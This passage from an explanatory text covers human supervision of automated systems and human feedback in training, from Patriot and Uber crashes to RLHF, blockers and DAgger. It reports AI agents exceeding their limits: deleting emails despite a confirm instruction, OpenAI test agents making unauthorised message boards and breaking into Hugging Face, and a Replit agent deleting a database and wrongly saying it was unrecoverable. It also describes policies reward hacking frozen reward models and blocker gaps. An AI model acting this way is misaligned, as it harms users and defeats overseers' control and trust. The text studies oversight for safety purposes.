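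Some supervisors may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) taught 52 software developers an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs most when supervising a programming agent. One short lesson does not show what happens over a career, though, and developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

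### What supervisors could see, and when

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge that should have identified it as friendly. The battery's crew saw a missile coming at them on their screen, and they could not check it against a wider picture of the air traffic because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, and they fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer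 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

That crew was formally in the loop, because the missile could not launch without their decision. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

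In both cases the operators noticed the track immediately, but the second step failed. Their screens showed the computer's conclusion but little of the evidence they needed to question it. The US Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties. With so many Patriot units in the area, there were millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, and even a tiny error rate would eventually lead to deaths.

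In 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

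| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; each switch discards her earlier movements | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
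| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | – | Brakes |

Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. At that speed it covered 21 metres in a little over a second. When the operator looked up, it was already slightly too late to stop short of the pedestrian, and the alarm came most of a second after that. An operator who saw the woman as soon as the radar detected her would have had about four and a half seconds to begin braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

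The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. But the board also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and blamed Uber for doing too little about it. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times. A camera in the car recorded her behaviour, but Uber rarely checked the footage, and it had removed the second operator from the car. On Mackworth's evidence, a lone watcher on a familiar route was likely to stop paying attention eventually.

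In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described on X how her agent had deleted emails from her inbox despite her instruction to confirm before acting. The agent had behaved well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. Yue saw the deletions on her phone and messaged the agent, but this had no effect, so she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

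Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do within moments. All the delay came in acting on that decision, because the only working switch was in another room.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside evaluator METR examined the main phase of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the weeks before and after that phase.

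- **Late May:** an internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not.
- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **4 July:** the agents' traffic knocks out an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI opens a security investigation the next day and pauses a number of tests.
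- **7 July:** OpenAI approves a restart.
- **8 July:** agents set up a new message board.
- **11 July:** the attack on Hugging Face begins.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off the intruders' access, still not knowing who they are.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face makes the intrusion public. The next day OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
- **19 July:** an alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests.
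- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, and it says so publicly a day later.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days and ended because the company shut the intruders out. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until the ninth day after the attack began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because people at OpenAI had seen relevant signs more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or what it meant. The first step had succeeded, but the observation never reached the people responsible for the next two.

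### What watching catches that approval misses

A supervisor can see a sequence of actions, while an approver sees them one at a time and can miss a trend. Suppose the invoice agent's typical payment to a supplier rises by 1% a day. The payments double in 70 days, but an approver who compares each one with the previous day's sees nothing odd. The drift would be obvious to a supervisor looking at a chart of the past three months.

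Repetition is just as hard to detect by looking at one request at a time. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital switched on new trading software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. The old code on that server did not register when orders had gone through, so it kept sending more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that in 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Each trade looked ordinary, and the fault was visible only in the number of trades and their rapidly growing cost.

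Knight's staff saw that something was badly wrong but misdiagnosed it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old code on those servers began to misfire too. Acting on a wrong diagnosis can be worse than not acting, which is an argument for a switch that halts everything.

Some patterns show up only across many systems. OpenAI's agents brought down the package server through the volume of their traffic, though each request on its own might have looked like a routine software download. Hugging Face also had to connect separate signals to discover the intrusion into its systems, which it did after a language model sorted through them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, too many for anyone to approve or even read as they occurred.

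Supervisors get this advantage only if their display combines actions. Someone reading a log line by line sees one action at a time, as an approver does, but too late to refuse it. Totals and rates are more useful, such as spending per hour or the number of records changed since the morning. A count of how often the agent has repeated a command and got the same result is also useful, because it can show someone who knows nothing about the task that the agent is stuck.

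### Do the remedies work?

**Alarms** relieve people of constant watching, but they can easily create more work than they save. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which five are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 4.5 real ones a day, so only one alarm in 223 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the work to three and a half hours and makes one alarm in 23 real. When harm is this rare, lowering the false-alarm rate can help the supervisor more than catching the remaining 10% of harmful actions.

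Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk (2013) reported that between 72% and 99% of hospital alarms are false, and that staff respond by turning them down, switching them off or ignoring them. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, which they feared would make their car swerve or brake violently for no reason, so they held back braking for a second without alerting the operator. The car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. In a simulation that assumed perfect sensors, the factory-fitted Volvo system, which Uber's software disabled when it was driving, would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have saved the pedestrian.

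An alarm also speeds up only the first step, which is noticing the problem. The alert of 27 June reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who looked into it and let the test continue. It helps if the alarm quickly reaches someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the system. After intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

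**Automatic pauses** make a system stop and wait when a measurement crosses a limit, even if the supervisor is slow to react. A person who was on the loop is then temporarily in it. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. An agent could pause in the same way after spending a set amount or deleting a set number of files.

This works where stopping is safe. For a moving car, the equivalent is braking. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its own emergency braking active, and no reaction from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations again assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own system. Even so, they suggest that automatic braking can prevent a collision or reduce its speed in the last second and a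 half, when no supervisor could.

Pausing a system gives investigators time, but they still have to work out what went wrong. OpenAI paused tests after the July outage, closed the security hole it had found, and restarted them before investigators understood what the agents had been doing. The agents had a new message board within about a day.

**Slower action** gives the supervisor more time to step in before harm occurs. A system can limit how many messages an agent may send or delete per minute, or briefly delay a payment before it leaves the account. People often want agents for their speed, so it makes sense to slow down only actions that could do serious damage. The limit must also apply to all the agents together, because a hundred agents that may each delete ten files a minute can delete a thousand files a minute between them.

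Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction for a different reason. They want agents to stop at well-chosen points so that the supervisor has to think about the situation, and they want organisations to rotate supervisors before their attention fades. Their paper argues for these measures without testing them, though Mackworth's results with rest periods support at least the rotation. There is also a little evidence that varied work helps. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who found it repetitive to review an AI assistant's conversations. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but this does not show that they caught more errors.

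**Reversible steps** can give people days or weeks longer to prevent permanent harm. In July 2025 a programming agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

To compare these remedies, suppose the agent in the inbox case deletes 100 emails a minute and its owner needs six minutes to notice, understand, decide and reach the switch.

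| Arrangement | Emails lost for good |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 600 |
| Limit of 10 deletions a minute | 60 |
| Automatic pause after 20 deletions | 20 |
| Deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days | 0, if the owner notices within 30 days |

The bin works best and doesn't interrupt the agent's legitimate work, so reversibility seems the remedy to try first. The bin fails if the agent can empty it, and an agent with broad access may well be able to delete backups too. Someone must also notice the loss within the 30 days, which may not happen if nobody checks the inbox any more.

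Some actions cannot be reversed. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines, but it could not delete the intruders' copies of its data. When a system publishes a secret or fires a missile, the supervisor has almost no time to intervene before the harm occurs. Someone must approve each such action beforehand, or the system must be unable to take it.

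## How people's judgements become a training signal

Stopping an agent does not change its policy, so a person's judgement must also be used in training to keep the agent from repeating the mistake. People can rarely score everything a system does. A policy for a video game can need thousands of hours of practice, and watching one thousand hours would take a full-time employee about six months. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each judgement. A person can compare two pieces of behaviour, praise or criticise the system as it works, or step in and change what it is doing.

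### Comparing clips of behaviour

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each one a consistent score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. It runs three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model.
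2. Software picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A training process adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's choices better.

The policy's new behaviour supplies new clips, the answers improve the reward model, and the policy then trains against the improved version.

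The person says only which clip is better, but the reward model has to give a number for every moment. The two are connected by the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the reward model gives the two clips, each summed over the length of the clip, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With sums of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the person should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

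Training penalises the reward model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the answers so far, so a surprising answer moves the two sums closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps a careless click from counting as very strong evidence.

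The contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. With 700 comparisons, policies for simulated robots did nearly as well as policies trained on the task's true reward. Results on Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In a racing game, human judgements worked better than the game's own score because people gave credit for getting closer to overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

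The method is most useful when nobody can write down a formula for the goal. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The researchers spread the comparisons throughout training. People answered most of the questions early on, and the rate of questions halved each time the total amount of practice doubled. Some questions had to come late because an improving policy reaches situations that the reward model was not trained on. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start, some policies behaved bizarrely.

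Comparison is now so common that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" often refers only to learning from comparisons. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and concluded that pairwise comparisons are a very limited form of feedback. For example, a driver who prefers one clip of a lane change to another has not said whether the problem was the speed, the gap or the missing indicator.

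### Praise and criticism

A trainer can also watch the system work and press one button for "good" and another for "bad", a method similar to animal training. Deciding what a press means is difficult, and two algorithms that learn from these presses, TAMER and COACH, use them differently.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It treats praise as a reward that belongs to a particular action in a particular situation, and it learns to predict that reward. At each step, the algorithm

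1. checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the last step, and leaves its predictions alone if not;
2. otherwise compares the trainer's signal with the one it predicted, and moves its prediction towards the real one;
3. takes whichever action now has the highest predicted praise.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, whereas TAMER maximises only the next piece of praise, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. A trainer who praises a car for slowing down before a bend has taken the bend into account, so TAMER does not need to calculate how slowing down will help later.

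People also react late. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, so when actions follow each other quickly, a press refers to an earlier action. In one of their tests, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, and TAMER divided the credit among the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press.

Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris. Their teaching helped the programs learn very quickly but limited how well they eventually played. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 66 lines. A genetic algorithm, which improves its players by trial and error without a trainer, eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing after 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program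 further.

TAMER works best if the same action in the same situation always earns the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. On its first two walks, the dog cut straight across the green squares, took a needlessly long route round them, or took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the long route. Participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50, and their ratings depended on what the dog had done before. The average was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the long route, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest permitted one.

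MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") to treat feedback as a comment on the current policy. Their model of what a trainer means is a quantity called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total expected from following the current policy from s onward. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the system usually does. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the long route 6 and crossing the green squares 0.

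| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of the long route | Advantage of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always crosses the squares | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Crosses half the time, otherwise takes the shortest route | 5 | +1 | +5 |
| Crosses 10% of the time, otherwise takes the shortest route | 9 | −3 | +1 |
| Always takes the shortest route | 10 | −4 | 0 |

As the dog improves, the trainer starts criticizing the long route they used to praise, and gradually stops praising the shortest route once the dog always takes it.

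COACH puts the trainer's feedback directly into the rule that changes the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the size of each adjustment and f is the feedback. The last term is the direction to move θ to make the action just taken more probable. If f is +1, the action becomes more probable, and if f is −1, it becomes less probable. If the trainer is silent, nothing changes, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would record the silence as a reward of zero, so behaviour that used to earn praise would seem to have got worse.

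TAMER also ignores silence, but weak praise can make it abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. If TAMER predicts praise of 10 for staying and the trainer gives 1, it lowers its estimate of the value of staying. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

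With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, such as following a ball. TAMER failed at the two that had to be built up from simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH would use the feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later adapted COACH to neural networks, which learned simple tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

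The advantage explains why praise fades, but it does not fully match the feedback people gave the virtual dogs. A dog that already took the long route was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero. Participants scolded it anyway, at least as harshly as they scolded the dogs that had got worse. They were probably comparing the dog with both its past behaviour and what they wanted it to do. Trainers also can't see the policy itself and have to guess at it from what the system does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses three kinds of feedback that trainers might give, including the advantage, and finds that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour with any of them. It proposes a variant and proves that the variant converges for all three.

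A rating of "bad" does not tell the system what to do instead. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) tested hints such as "more to the left". In a billiards game, they needed about a fifth as many hints as good-or-bad scores to speed up learning by the same amount. For a simulated four-legged robot finding its way to a goal, they needed nearly a tenth as many. Software gave the feedback in these comparisons, so they measure how much information a hint carries, not how reliably people give hints.

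### Blocking dangerous actions

When people give feedback through comparisons or praise, the system has to do something bad before anyone can mark it as bad. This is acceptable in Tetris but not when a car is learning to avoid pedestrians. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every action a learning system proposed. If an action would be catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the system received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The person was on the loop, because actions went ahead unless the person intervened. The penalty also made each intervention a training signal.

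The researchers tested this on three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. Two of the researchers acted as overseer and watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down. The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions too, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. The Blocker then took over from the human overseer, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

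Without oversight, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder partly because the policy could gain points by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it could replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the policy began to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise that position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames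 in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, and the death rate fell to a twentieth. A network that imitates a human judge has gaps, and a policy that keeps exploring can find them by chance and then be rewarded for using them.

Removing the Blocker after the penalties had taught the policy what to avoid also failed. Even after mastering Pong, the policy attempted the forbidden move about once in every 100 episodes. When the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its preferred action, the attempts stopped. They concluded that the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old lesson while it trains on new experience. A policy that never enters the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalties that taught it to stay out.

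Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to check one action, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of actions a person has to check to find one such example. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But that system was a beginner that attempted catastrophes all the time. A system that had already learned to avoid them would attempt one in about 100,000 actions, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. The safer the system already is, the more human time it takes to train a replacement for its overseer.

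Better use of each example reduces N but not ρ, which grows as the system improves. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) trained blockers on only 500 to 2,000 steps of human oversight. The version built on a model of the environment agreed with the human about 20% more often than the version without one, and it missed no dangerous action in the test data at three of the four training sizes.

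### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

A person can also show the system what to do. The simplest method, imitation learning, is to record an expert at work and train a policy to copy the recording. However, the recording contains only the situations the expert gets into, and a policy that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations the recording doesn't cover.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert, in this case a planning program. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy often walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck against it, because it had no example of how to get out of that position. More recordings of the expert did not help.

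The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it got into.
3. The new examples join the old ones, the policy trains on all of them, and the second step begins again.

The expert's answers now cover the places where the policy's own mistakes lead, including the spot right in front of the obstacle.

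Ross and colleagues calculated limits on how much worse than the expert pure imitation and DAgger can do. Let e be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice at any one step, let T be the number of steps, and let each step carry a penalty of at most 1. Pure imitation can add up to e × T² to the expert's total penalty. DAgger can add at most about u × e × T, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small. For e = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the limits are 100 for imitation and 1 for DAgger.

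A limit of 100 mistakes over 100 steps guarantees nothing, since it allows the policy to fail at every step. A typical bad case is milder. If a policy has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and gets every step wrong from then on, it will get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, which is still far more than 1.

DAgger's advantage depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, as when a car drives off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the two limits are the same. The comparison also assumes the same error rate, e, for both methods, although e is measured in the expert's situations for imitation and in the situations the policy itself gets into for DAgger, which are more varied and may be harder to learn.

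The practical results agree with the theory. In a racing game whose track floats in space, a human expert supplied the correct steering. A policy that only copied the expert kept falling off, and extra laps of data did not help because the expert's laps were all alike. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons during training for the same reason. Both a policy and a reward model need human judgements about the situations the system actually reaches.

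### Robots trained with human corrections

DAgger requires the expert to label every situation, which is tedious, and the policy still makes its mistakes while the expert labels them. Researchers who work with real robots usually let a person take over the controls when something goes wrong and hand them back afterwards. The takeover corrects the action at once, and its recording becomes training data.

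HIL-SERL, introduced by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, is the baseline for most recent work. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the person can take over at any moment with a device like a joystick. A separate network uses the camera images to detect when the task is complete, and the robot gets a reward only then. Robots trained this way assembled parts of a car dashboard and knocked a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They reached near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of practice. They succeeded about twice as often as policies that only imitated the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. Because the robot also learns from its own successes, it can become better than the person who corrects it.

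The share of steps under human control shows how much help a robot still needs, and it starts high and falls as the robot learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator control the robot completely for the first three to five episodes and then hold back. If the robot goes badly off course, the operator should let it explore until time runs out, and demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row. The paper's experiments suggest that frequent help in uncertain situations can slow learning. Over the whole of training, the human share can still be large. In *Q-OIL*, a 2026 study by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues with eight participants and three simulated tasks, people controlled about one in five of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps.

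Newer systems reduce this share by having software make some of the corrections. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a trained program decides when to step in and help the robot. On five real tasks, people controlled 57% fewer steps than with HIL-SERL, and average success rose by 8.6%. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates all corrections automatically from a single human demonstration. In tests where the robot always started from the same position, the corrections stopped permanently once it had completed the task with fewer than ten, because the demonstration might not show the best way to do the task and correcting the robot towards it forever could hold it back. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the helper program keeps learning alongside the robot, but a person can still override both for safety.

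A falling share of human control is a good sign only if operators step in when they should. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take over when the robot has made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad move, so the mistake that caused the trouble may lie well before the takeover. *ReF-HIL* (2026) deals with this by also correcting up to ten of the robot's own steps immediately before each takeover. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats each takeover as a comparison in which the person preferred their own action to the robot's. It uses these comparisons to lower the credit for poor steps in attempts that succeeded only because someone helped.

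The corrections were often mediocre, and worse than the same people's demonstrations. Some participants steered the robot towards a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had begun to grasp it from the right. DAgger trains a policy to copy the expert, so the policy would copy these flaws too. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small bonus for the steps a person controlled, which encourages it to try similar actions without forcing it to adopt them. As people intervene less often, the bonus matters less and the reward for completing the task comes to dominate.

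A robot trained naively on such a bonus would learn to get stuck, because reinforcement learning passes credit back from a reward to the actions that led to it, and getting stuck leads to a human takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of future reward, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the one without it to pass credit back to earlier steps. Robots trained this way succeeded 10 to 50% more often than those trained with competing methods.

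## What systems do when human feedback stops

People correct a robot less often as it improves, and sooner or later they stop. If training stops too, the policy stays as it is. But practice is much easier to get than human attention, so developers often keep training the policy against a frozen reward model.

### How a frozen reward model goes wrong

The trouble develops in four steps:

1. People judge a sample of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions are accurate for behaviour that resembles the sample.
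2. Training changes the policy to raise its score, so its behaviour resembles the sample less and less.
3. The reward model scores some of the unfamiliar behaviour too low and some too high. Training makes the underrated behaviour rarer and the overrated behaviour more common.
4. Nobody judges the new behaviour, so the reward model goes on overrating it and the policy goes on producing it.

A company might train an assistant to answer customers' emails. Its staff compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one, because it leaves less out. The reward model learns that longer is better. The assistant then starts writing answers of 300 words, and later 600, and its score rises each time, although few customers read to the end. If the staff had compared some 600-word answers with 200-word ones, the reward model would have learned to give lower scores to answers that are too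 long.

A reward model can do this damage even if its errors average zero. Suppose it scores 1,000 unfamiliar answers that are all equally good, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, an answer picked at random has an error of zero, but the top-scoring answer is overrated by more than three points. Training favours the top-scoring answers, so it favours overrated ones. People can't detect the problem from the score alone, because it rises whether the answers are getting better or the errors are getting larger.

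### Pong and other Atari games

When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training instead of spreading them out, the Atari policies performed poorly, even though they got about as many comparisons as usual. In these tests, a program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip that had earned more points. Since the program made no mistakes, the failure came from the timing of the judgements.

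In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and one scores when the other misses. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so its clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones.

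The endless volleys are a harmless example of persistent pathological behaviour. Christiano and colleagues concluded from them that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training.

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested frozen reward models more directly. The researchers trained policies on nine Atari games using both comparisons and an expert player's demonstrations. A full run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a gradually falling rate. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new policy against it from scratch.

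The new policy did not do significantly better than the policies with online feedback in any game, even though its reward model was finished from the first step, which should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the real score fell, because the new policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

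These reward models had learned from comparisons made throughout a successful run, which covered both beginner and skilled play. They were still open to exploitation, since a new policy may take a different route through the game from the one that supplied the clips. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the reward models tracked the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, and that policies could exploit the imprecise timing. For instance, a reward model that gives credit a moment before the player reaches a treasure might reward a policy for repeatedly approaching the treasure and backing away.

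Policies trained with online feedback still found loopholes, but the feedback closed them. Once a policy exploited an error in the predicted reward often enough, the behaviour appeared in the clips and the judge marked it down. Scores sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

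The evidence is limited because the judge in most of the experiments was a program, and real people make errors of their own. Freezing the reward model also did little harm in the other six games. Each frozen model was used to train a new policy from scratch, which tries many things that a competent policy no longer does. The experiment therefore shows the danger of reusing an old reward model for a new policy more clearly than the danger of letting a trained policy continue.

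It also shows that "online" feedback can be sparse. The judge saw less than 1% of the policy's steps. The rate of comparisons fell to half its initial level after 5 million steps and to about an eleventh by the end. When people were the judges, they labelled new clips about every six hours, and the policy took about 1.2 million steps in between. They had to give feedback often enough to keep up with changes in the policy's behaviour, which is much less work than watching all of it.

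### Forgetting old disasters

Even with an accurate reward, a policy can go wrong through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old lessons during further training. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and can step left or right. The player earns more reward each turn for standing higher, but falls off if they go too far right, which ends the game. The best strategy is to climb almost to the edge and step back whenever it gets too close.

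A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, quickly learned to do this. With further training, it began always moving right, and the player started falling again. The algorithm learns from a stored record of recent experience. Once the player stops falling, safe moves gradually replace the old falls in the record. In the remaining examples, higher is always better, and the network extends that pattern past the edge. The player then falls again, which puts falls back into the record and restarts the cycle.

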